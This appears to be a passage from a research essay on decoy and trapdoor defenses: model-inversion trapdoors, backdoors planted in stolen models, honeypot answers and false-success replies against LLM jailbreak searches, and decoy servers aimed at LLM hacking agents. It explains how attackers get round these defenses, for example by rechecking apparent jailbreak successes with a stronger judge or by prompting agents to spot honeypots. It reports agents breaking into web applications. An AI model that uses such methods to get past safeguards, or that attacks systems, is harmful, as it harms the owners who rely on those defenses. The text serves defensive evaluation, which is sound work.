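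Trap-MID still did better than the other defenses under the same attack, the best of which allowed 87.6 percent. But most of its lead in the table disappears once the attacker suspects a trapdoor, even if the attacker knows nothing about the triggers.

### Later tests of Trap-MID

Liu and Chen also tested Trap-MID on a ResNet-152 model against PPA, an attack on larger photographs. With its default settings, Trap-MID only lowered the attack's accuracy from 80.6 to 65.9 percent. Tuning the blend ratio and the loss weight for this model lowered it to 0.25 percent. In *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) ran PPA on another collection of faces, FaceScrub. The attack's accuracy was 40.1 percent with Trap-MID and 88.2 percent without it.

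Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, then changed two ordinary settings of PPA, replacing its loss function and increasing its learning rate tenfold. The columns headed "strongest" give the best result from the standard attack and two altered versions.

| Faces and model | Undefended, standard | Undefended, strongest | Trap-MID, standard | Trap-MID, strongest |
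|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub, ResNet-152 | 82.3% | 96.9% | 40.1% | 87.3% |
| FaceScrub, DenseNet-169 | 89.0% | 97.8% | 52.9% | 84.3% |
| CelebA, ResNet-152 | 45.9% | 69.5% | 9.2% | 30.2% |
| CelebA, DenseNet-169 | 50.3% | 67.4% | 19.8% | 27.3% |

Trap-MID keeps little of its protection on FaceScrub, but it still more than halves the attack's accuracy on CelebA. Smith and colleagues call these attacks adaptive, but they applied the same two changes to every defense, and neither change uses any knowledge of trapdoors. The image trapdoors showed the same weakness when their designers varied CW's learning rate, although smaller steps helped the attacker in that case and larger ones did here. Perhaps a generator has to make very fine adjustments to reproduce a faint trigger, and large steps pass over it.

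However, the changes slightly lowered the accuracy of IF-GMI, a newer attack, against Trap-MID. Standard IF-GMI had already reached 63.3 percent on FaceScrub, well above standard PPA.

These percentages depend on the classifier used to evaluate the faces. When Smith and colleagues evaluated the same reconstructions with a classifier trained to resist adversarial examples, Trap-MID's 40.1 percent on FaceScrub fell to 23.2 percent, and the 87.3 percent fell to 65.5 percent. *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (2025) re-examined 27 attack set-ups and found that the usual classifiers often identify a person in an image that doesn't really show them. The figures are therefore better for comparing defenses than for estimating how much of anyone's face has leaked.

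Trap-MID also makes the model far easier to fool. Smith and colleagues tested it with AutoAttack, a standard set of four adversarial attacks, allowing each pixel value to change by at most 0.0005, or about an eighth of one brightness step. The undefended ResNet-152 still labelled 85.3 percent of FaceScrub images correctly, while the one with Trap-MID labelled none correctly. Some loss of robustness was to be expected, because a trapdoor is a planted weakness. An owner could add a detector to compensate. Liu and Chen's detector caught more than 78 percent of AutoAttack's images when larger pixel changes were allowed.

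This loss of robustness may explain part of the protection. Torp and colleagues trained models to be as easy to fool as possible. For each image, they computed a tiny change towards a random label and trained the model to give the changed image that label. This amounts to a trapdoor with a new trigger for every image. On FaceScrub, PPA's accuracy against such a model was 5.8 percent, and the altered versions did no better. Perhaps Trap-MID works less because of its fixed triggers than because a tiny change can give almost any face any label. However, most of PLG-MI's reconstructions resembled the signature, which is evidence against this explanation, at least for that attack.

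### A backdoor for the thief

A model thief queries a company's online service and trains a substitute on the answers. *HoneypotNet* (2025) describes a way for the model's owner to plant a backdoor in that substitute. Unlike the contractor in the BadNets study, the owner cannot stamp a trigger on the training images, because the thief supplies them. The owner controls only the answers, and so uses a shadow model to simulate the theft and find answers that will leave the backdoor in a copy.

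If a competitor later offers a suspiciously similar model, the owner can send it images that carry the trigger. The backdoor doesn't have to work every time. If an independently trained model would give the chosen label to 10 percent of such images, the chance that it would do so for at least 12 out of 20 is less than one in ten million. The owner needs to check that 10 percent figure on unrelated models, because some patterns push almost any model towards the same label.

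As in the BadNets study, accuracy on ordinary images won't reveal the backdoor. A thief who suspects it could train the copy further on images they labelled themselves, or query the model with generated images. The defense is meant for thieves who choose their queries from existing images.

The owner also has to find the copy and be able to query it. If the thief uses the copy privately, for instance to compute adversarial examples, the backdoor doesn't help. *Let Them Steal* (2026) objects that HoneypotNet and similar methods detect a theft only after it has succeeded. It proposes a honeypot for language models that redirects the thief's questions during the theft.

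### Training a chatbot to fail badly

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. Developers usually try to make jailbreaks rarer. In *Training with Honeypots*, Pandey, Jin and colleagues (2026) also tried to make successful jailbreaks less useful. They observed that once a jailbreak works, models tend to give correct, usable answers, and that more harmful answers are often more likely, so they wanted the model to produce a less useful answer first.

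Their honeypots are 5,000 answers that look harmful but are misleading or nonsensical. In one example, the model agrees to help write hate mail to a public figure and then recommends invisible stamps. Four automated judges, which researchers use to decide whether an attack has worked, classified this answer as harmful, but a human reader did not.

During training, the model's existing safeguard learns to suppress the honeypots along with genuinely harmful answers, so the model should still refuse when it can. An extra loss term trains the model to prefer a honeypot to a usable answer if the safeguard fails. This term resembles direct preference optimisation, a common method that trains a model on pairs of answers and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one. If a jailbroken model is four times as likely to give usable instructions as nonsense, the term lowers that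 ratio without making either answer likely overall.

After this training, attacks on Qwen3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, succeeded slightly less often. The operational success rate, which counts only answers that someone could act on, also fell. Human annotators found the model's answers less actionable and often nonsensical. Pandey and colleagues also tested Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B. According to the paper's abstract and summary, the training on average reduced the number of successful attacks and made the remaining ones less useful, with no loss on normal tasks.

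The fall in ordinary success rates is more surprising, because if judges count honeypots as harmful, replacing usable answers with honeypots should not change the rate. The improvement probably came from the other part of the training, which exposed the safeguard to more kinds of answers to suppress.

Pandey and colleagues mention no test against an attacker who knows about the honeypots. Such an attacker could discard a nonsensical answer and try again. The model could presumably still produce a usable answer, since the training only makes such answers less likely. An attacker with the model's parameters could also undo this change with further training.

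### Telling an automated search that it has won

Many jailbreaks come from automated searches. One language model writes a prompt, the target answers, and a judge scores the answer. The search revises the prompt until the judge reports success. *Proactive defense against LLM Jailbreak* (2025) exploits this stopping rule. When the defense recognises a malicious prompt, it returns a harmless answer that looks like a successful jailbreak. The judge accepts it, and the search stops with a prompt that has not jailbroken the target.

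The paper reports that this reduced attack success rates by up to 94 percent across a range of models and attacks without making the model worse at following ordinary instructions. It also improved results when combined with existing filters.

A filter that responds to recognised jailbreak prompts with a false success doesn't have to be very good, because one recognised prompt is enough to end the attacker's search. Suppose that each prompt has a 5 percent chance of working, that a filter independently catches 20 percent of prompts, and that the attacker tries up to 20 prompts. With no filter, the attacker succeeds 64 percent of the time. If the filter only blocks what it catches, this falls to 56 percent, because the attacker keeps trying. If each catch produces a false success and ends the search, it falls to about 17 percent.

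If the attacker checks every apparent success and resumes the search when the answer turns out to be worthless, the success rate goes back to 56 percent, the same as with ordinary blocking. So in this example the decoy does no harm, but nearly all its advantage over a plain filter depends on the attacker trusting the judge. The paper's main findings don't include a test against an attacker who expects false successes.

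### Catching attackers or misleading them

The image trapdoors, DARCY and HoneypotNet all use decoys to detect malicious inputs or stolen models. The owner must keep a signature or trigger secret and have access to the attacker's input or the stolen copy. In return, an attacker who can't see the detector may not know whether an attack has worked until they submit it.

Trap-MID and the two jailbreak defenses only mislead the attacker, so they need no signature or threshold. Trap-MID also protects a model that its owner no longer controls. The weakness of these defenses is that the attacker may be able to tell a real success from a false one.

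Decoys are hard to recognise in model inversion, since the attacker presumably doesn't know what the person looks like. Variation between results may be a clue. Liu and Chen found that reconstructions from a Trap-MID model were more varied than usual, because any face with the trigger can be classified as the target person. An attacker who runs the search ten times and gets ten different-looking people has reason to suspect a decoy, but finding the right face still requires a better search, such as the one that aimed at the activations of public photographs.

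Whether a decoy response to a jailbreak fools the attacker depends on who reads it. A chemist would notice that a set of instructions can't work, but a novice might not. Automated searches rely on judge models to decide whether a jailbreak succeeded, and Pandey and colleagues describe cheap judges as fast but inaccurate and large ones as accurate but too slow. An attacker can therefore avoid being fooled by using a better judge, perhaps only on the answers that the cheap judge has already accepted. That would cost little, and less as large models become cheaper to run.

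Misleading decoys are also riskier than refusals for honest users. A pharmacist whose question about a dangerous drug combination sets off a filter can see a refusal and look elsewhere, but would have no warning that a convincing answer was false.

Some newer systems combine the two purposes. *HoneyRoute* (2026) sends suspicious requests to a separate honeypot model, which reveals little and keeps the attacker talking so that the owner can study them. *HoneyTrap* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses several cooperating agents to deceive jailbreakers. Both systems depend on the attacker not noticing the deception.

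The clearest figures on how often attackers notice decoys come from decoy servers, which defenders now use against hacking agents built on language models. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites one such agent that correctly identified open-source honeypots 19 percent of the time, and 97 percent of the time when its prompt included specific clues about what to look for. Other agents can skip any machine that looks like a honeypot, but they will then also skip some real machines.

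## When predicting the attacker's behaviour works

An owner who plants a trapdoor predicts that attackers will run an ordinary search and that the search will end in the trapdoor. This prediction is right more than nine times in ten when attackers run an ordinary search with standard settings, but attackers who changed their search got past the detector. Network administrators have relied on a similar prediction for about thirty years when they set out decoy servers, so predicting an attacker's behaviour can be useful. How well it works depends on what attackers can learn before they risk anything and on what the defender can do once an alarm goes off.

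### Who moves last

The designer of a defense *d* usually measures its detection rate *D* against some default attack $a_0$. An attacker who knows about *d* can choose any attack from the set *A* of those within their means, so the owner can count on only the lowest rate in that set:

$$\min_{a \in A} D(d, a) \;\le\; D(d, a_0)$$

A more attractive trapdoor raises the detection rate for standard attacks such as PGD. It raises the rate for attacks designed to evade the detector only if it also removes other ways to reach the protected label, and no term in the training objective does that. If a defense catches 98 percent of PGD attacks but only 10 percent of attacks that include the detector in their loss function, an owner who expects informed attackers should plan for a 10 percent detection rate.

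*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) applies this rule to defenses for language models. It judges a defense by the strongest attacker, who adapts to the defense's design and has no artificial limit on computing power. It argues that the amount of computation an attack needs doesn't provide real security if a cluster of GPUs can beat the defense in a day. By this standard, it matters little that small-step attacks on trapdoors need a thousand times as many steps.

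A defender can sometimes gain the advantage by moving last. A defender who had seen Carlini's best attack could have caught it by reversing the detector. Neuron sampling is meant to give the defender the last move every time, because the defender draws the neurons after the attacker has finished the image. However, an attacker can still prepare for the average draw.

### Lures are hard to keep secret

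Shan and colleagues wanted to plant weaknesses that were "easy to discover (and hard to ignore)" while keeping the signature secret. These aims conflict because the better a trapdoor attracts ordinary attacks, the more accurately those attacks reveal its signature. DARCY's planted words had the same problem.

Decoy servers face the same conflict, since they can only catch intruders who find them. But an intruder usually has to connect to a server to find out whether it is a decoy, and connecting sets off the alarm. An attacker with a copy of a trapdoored model can find the trapdoor on their own computer without the owner knowing.

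### What helps a decoy

The case for trapdoors is that many attackers will be less informed and patient than the opponents researchers imagine. Some will download a standard attack and run it without suspecting a trapdoor, and the trapdoor will catch most of them. But attackers can miss a trapdoor by luck, as some did in the designers' tests when they took very small steps.

An alarm may also cost the attacker something, such as an account or a foothold in a network that took weeks to gain. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt succeeds undetected, *V* the value of success to the attacker, and *C* the cost of setting off an alarm. If every other attempt sets off the alarm, an attempt is worthwhile when

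$$pV > (1-p)\,C$$

With a *p* of 5 percent, an attack is worthwhile only if success is worth more than 19 times the cost of an alarm. At the 40 percent that oracle attackers achieved against neuron sampling on MNIST, the threshold falls to 1.5 times that cost, and at 90 percent it falls to a ninth. Attackers who can practise in private can raise *p* before they risk an alarm. If a new account is free, *C* is close to zero, so an attack is worthwhile at almost any *p*.

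How far these conditions hold depends on where the decoy is. In the last column of the table, the attacker has a copy of the model and the owner runs a service that uses the same model with a detector.

| Condition | Decoy server in a network | Model kept on the owner's server | Model the attacker can copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker doesn't suspect a decoy | Often | Often | Often, but checking is free |
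| The attacker has few tries | Usually | If the owner limits queries | No, except for the final submission |
| An alarm is costly | Yes, if it cuts off access | If accounts are hard to replace | Only at the final submission |
| The attacker can't inspect the defense | Partly, since many decoys are open-source | Yes | The detector is hidden, but the model isn't |

Trapdoors were designed for the last column, where the conditions are worst. Carlini's break and the 2021 break both assumed an attacker with the model's parameters. The middle column has been tested much less. In the designers' test, a substitute model inherited the trapdoor, which is encouraging for owners who can keep their model private, but the attacks in that test weren't designed to avoid the trapdoor.

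### AI agents that meet decoys

Hacking agents built on language models give a useful comparison because researchers can run the same attack with and without telling the agent about decoys. In an early study, *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) of Palisade Research looked for such agents among real attackers. They put decoy servers online at ten addresses for about three months. The servers' login banners and command outputs contained hidden requests to language models, such as to send back a meaningless command. An ordinary script wouldn't understand the request, and a person would need several seconds to read and answer it, whereas AI agents typically answered within 1.7 seconds in the laboratory.

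The servers recorded 8,130,731 attempts, of which eight, or about one in a million, appeared to come from AI agents. The true number may be lower, because one of the two sessions that Reworr and Volkov describe had pauses of over ten seconds and more likely came from a person. They caution that their servers saw only a small part of the internet's attack traffic.

Those servers relied on language models' tendency to follow instructions in the text they read. Developers have since trained models to resist such instructions, so *Say Shibboleth* describes decoys that rely on the agent's goal instead. One is a fake service that offers credentials but first requires the agent to write a record explaining the change it is making. If the agent ignores this requirement, as it could a planted instruction, it doesn't get the credentials. The wording of such texts, together with any model name the agent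 gave, identified the right model among 15 candidates about 90 percent of the time. When the researchers told six models to give a false name, the names no longer helped to identify them, but the wording still did.

Trapdoors also rely on the attacker's habits, because the trapdoor is only the easiest of many ways to get the label the attacker wants.

Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, shows what happens when a decoy is optional. A small language model attacked a database that had a fake backup file, a fake internal service and one real flaw, a debugging page that leaked a working key. In both runs with decoys, the model ignored them, took the real key and exported the records within six requests. Ghifiardi then removed the leak and, in one version, put a fake key in its place. A smaller model attacked each version 20 times:

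| Version | Records stolen | Attacker identified and cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Real key leaked | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leak closed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leak closed, fake key in its place | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Closing the leak accounted for all the measurable reduction in theft, and the decoy added detection. The study is small and has one artificial target, and with 20 runs the true theft rate could still be as high as 16 percent. But it helps explain why image trapdoors are weak. Ghifiardi could replace the flaw with a decoy, but the owner of an image classifier doesn't know how to remove its natural adversarial examples and can only add a trapdoor alongside them.

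In another test, a legitimate AI agent that already had the correct key fetched a fake one, chose it over the real one and lost access. The usual argument for decoys, that honest users never touch them, may therefore be weaker when those users are also AI agents.

### Warning the agents

In *Rouxii*, Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026) raised the agent's recognition of decoys from 19 percent to 97 percent by changing only the prompt. They tested three models on eleven network set-ups. Signs of deception appeared about equally often with both prompts, but the models didn't interpret them as deception unless the prompt explained what to look for. False alarms on the real service stayed at 0.7 percent. Like the trapdoor, the decoys had looked strong against uninformed attackers but failed once attackers had that explanation.

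The decoys in that test were well-known open-source programs with published weaknesses. *Honeyval* (Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues, 2026) instead tested decoys in which a language model generates the responses of a web application. The researchers warned the agents that they might meet a honeypot but didn't explain how to recognise one. On average, the agents identified these decoys only 24 percent of the time, but recognised simple rule-based ones far more often. They also sent the new decoys an average of 78.5 requests, compared with 30.7 for the rule-based ones, which gave the defender more to study. Here too, overly aggressive lures made decoys easier to recognise, and the detection rate rose to 50 percent when the decoys tried to plant instructions for the agent.

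Suspecting decoys can hinder an attacker in a network. One agent that Vero and colleagues tested was good at spotting decoys, but it flagged real applications at a similarly high rate and so would have abandoned genuine targets. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) points out that an agent, unlike a fixed script, can use signs of deception to decide whether a machine is worth more effort. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a study of 130 professional security testers in which those who had heard there might be decoys made less progress, even when they couldn't identify them. An attacker who suspects a trapdoor in a copied model, by contrast, loses only some computing time.

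### Acting after the alarm

A network defender can also use one alarm to redirect the rest of the attack. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) planted decoy pages and fake passwords in web applications with real flaws. When a visitor interacted with a decoy or sent a recognisable attack to a risky page, the system silently redirected all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application.

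Claude Opus 4.8 broke into 26 of 40 applications without this defense and 5 of 40 with it. ARTEX, an attack program that criminals had already used in real intrusions, broke into 20 of 40 without the defense and none with it, although nine of the defended runs were invalid. On 20 new applications, the number of break-ins fell from 15 to zero. In about half of the defended ARTEX runs, the attack succeeded against the copy instead. The defense therefore didn't depend on the attacker failing or continuing to prefer the bait.

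Roh and colleagues compare this with two systems that leave the real flaw open to attack. AgentTrap only lowered the success rate of attacks from 95.8 to 79.2 percent. But AgentSnare had no reported real break-ins on 15 tasks, so leaving the flaw open doesn't always lead to a break-in.

An attacker who gets through before the first alarm still succeeds, and one who changes identity may start again as an unknown visitor. The agents had instructions to distrust convenient shortcuts, but nobody told them about the rerouting, so these results are weak evidence of how the defense would perform against an attacker who expects it. The defense still has an advantage over a trapdoor, because breaking into an application usually takes many requests, and an early mistake can spoil all the later ones. An adversarial image needs only one submission, which the attacker makes after finishing the search.

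### Defenses that passed their designers' tests

The trapdoor's designers had tested it against informed attackers, but their tests missed attacks that an outsider found in an afternoon. Such failures were common at the time. In 2020, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, by Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, examined thirteen defenses from three leading machine learning conferences. Almost all had come with adaptive tests, which had been rare in 2017, yet Tramèr and colleagues got around all thirteen without new techniques. They blamed the way designers had carried out their tests. Many had reused an attack that had broken an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one.

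One of the thirteen was a detector that compared a model's scores for an image with its scores for a noisy copy. Its designers expected noise to disturb adversarial examples more than ordinary images, and they had tested it against standard attacks that averaged over the noise. Tramèr and colleagues instead took a genuine image with a different label and altered their input until its scores matched that image's. This cut the defense's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 17 percent, and to zero once they also averaged over the noise. Tramèr and colleagues later used the same idea against trapdoors by aiming for the activations of benign images.

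Another defense combined four losses, and its designers failed to break it when they attacked all its components together. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that only one loss had much influence on the result, so they concentrated on that one. After they also made the scores of their adversarial images match those of genuine images to evade a detection step, accuracy fell to 1 percent. An elaborate attack can therefore be a weak test, because it may be harder to optimise than a simple one. This may also be why the trapdoor's designers did badly with a loss that balanced three quantities.

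Researchers who attack defenses choose which ones to examine, so their successes don't give a failure rate for the whole field. But Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen defenses before they knew the outcomes, and they reported every result. They said that a defense needs a strong adaptive test before anyone can claim it works, but they didn't call the underlying ideas worthless.

Repairs can make a defense harder to evaluate, as happened with one presented at the IEEE S&P security conference in 2024. After Carlini broke it by changing one line of the evaluation code, its designers released a version with a component their paper hadn't described. He broke that version by changing one line too. They then released a third version with much larger changes, which he broke by disabling one line. Shan and colleagues, in contrast, printed Carlini's attacks in their paper and called their repairs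 preliminary.

The 2024 paper also contained results that no defense could achieve. It reported more than 60 percent accuracy on MNIST when an attacker could change each pixel by 0.5 on a scale of 0 to 1. Changes of that size let an attacker turn any digit into a plain grey square. The model has to give every grey square the same label, so it can be right only about 10 percent of the time. The paper also reported higher accuracy under attack (94 percent) than without one (83 percent), and its reviewers should have recognized this as a sign that the attacks weren't working.

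The pattern has continued with language models. Nasr and colleagues got past twelve recent defenses against jailbreaks and planted instructions, with attack success rates above 90 percent for most of them. For most of the defenses, the originally reported rates were close to zero.

### Two readings of the break

Carlini doesn't expect published defenses to be perfect, but he would like breaking them to require a new kind of attack, because researchers can learn something about adversarial examples from such an attack. He thinks they learn little from a break that only takes gradient descent on a sensible loss function, except that one idea doesn't work. The trapdoor's designers were more hopeful. They called for harder tests with tailored attacks but still considered honeypots a promising direction.

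Carlini's verdict fits the part of his attack that used the true signature, since many earlier detectors had been broken in the same way, but it understates the importance of the part that recovered the signature. That part exploited a conflict between luring attackers and keeping the lure secret, which affects other decoys too.

The designers' conclusion is sound but doesn't go far enough. They had already run an attack tailored to their defense, and it had mostly failed. Nearly all the designers whose defenses Tramèr and colleagues checked had also run adaptive tests. Asking for more adaptive tests won't help much if designers stop as soon as the attack fails.

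### Tests for a new lure

These failures suggest that the designer of a new lure should first test it against an attacker who knows everything, including the detector and any secret pattern, and increase the perturbation budget until the attack succeeds every time. If the attack never reaches that point, it is probably faulty, as in AI-Guardian's original evaluation. If the attack succeeds at the normal budget, the defense relies on secrecy, and the designer should measure how much work it takes to uncover the secret.

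To test a lure, the designer should run default attacks, use them to estimate where the lure is, and attack again with that estimate, counting how many alarms this sets off. If the attacker can do all of this on a copy of the model, it sets off no alarms and secrecy adds very little. The designer should also test a separate attack that aims for the activations of genuine inputs with the target label, since an attacker could avoid the lure this way as well as by moving away from it.

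A designer should also test the attack's ordinary settings, varying each one until detection stops falling. Smaller steps weakened the image trapdoor, larger steps weakened Trap-MID, and skipping the 20 best words nearly disabled DARCY when it had only one trapdoor. None of these changes required knowledge of the defense.

If the defense makes random choices, the attack should average over them, and the designer should report the attack's chance of success over both one attempt and several. The designer should also keep the false positive rate fixed across tests, so that a stricter detector isn't mistaken for a better lure.

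The designer also needs a control without the lure. Ghifiardi's middle version showed that closing the leak had prevented the thefts. Comparing only the first and last versions would have wrongly suggested that the decoy had prevented them. For an image classifier, the control could be a detector trained on ordinary attacks against an undefended model and tested against the same adaptive attackers.

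Finally, the designer should publish the code, leave the defense unchanged, and invite people who did not help build it to try to break it. If they succeed and the designer repairs it, the result is a new defense and has to go through all the same tests again.
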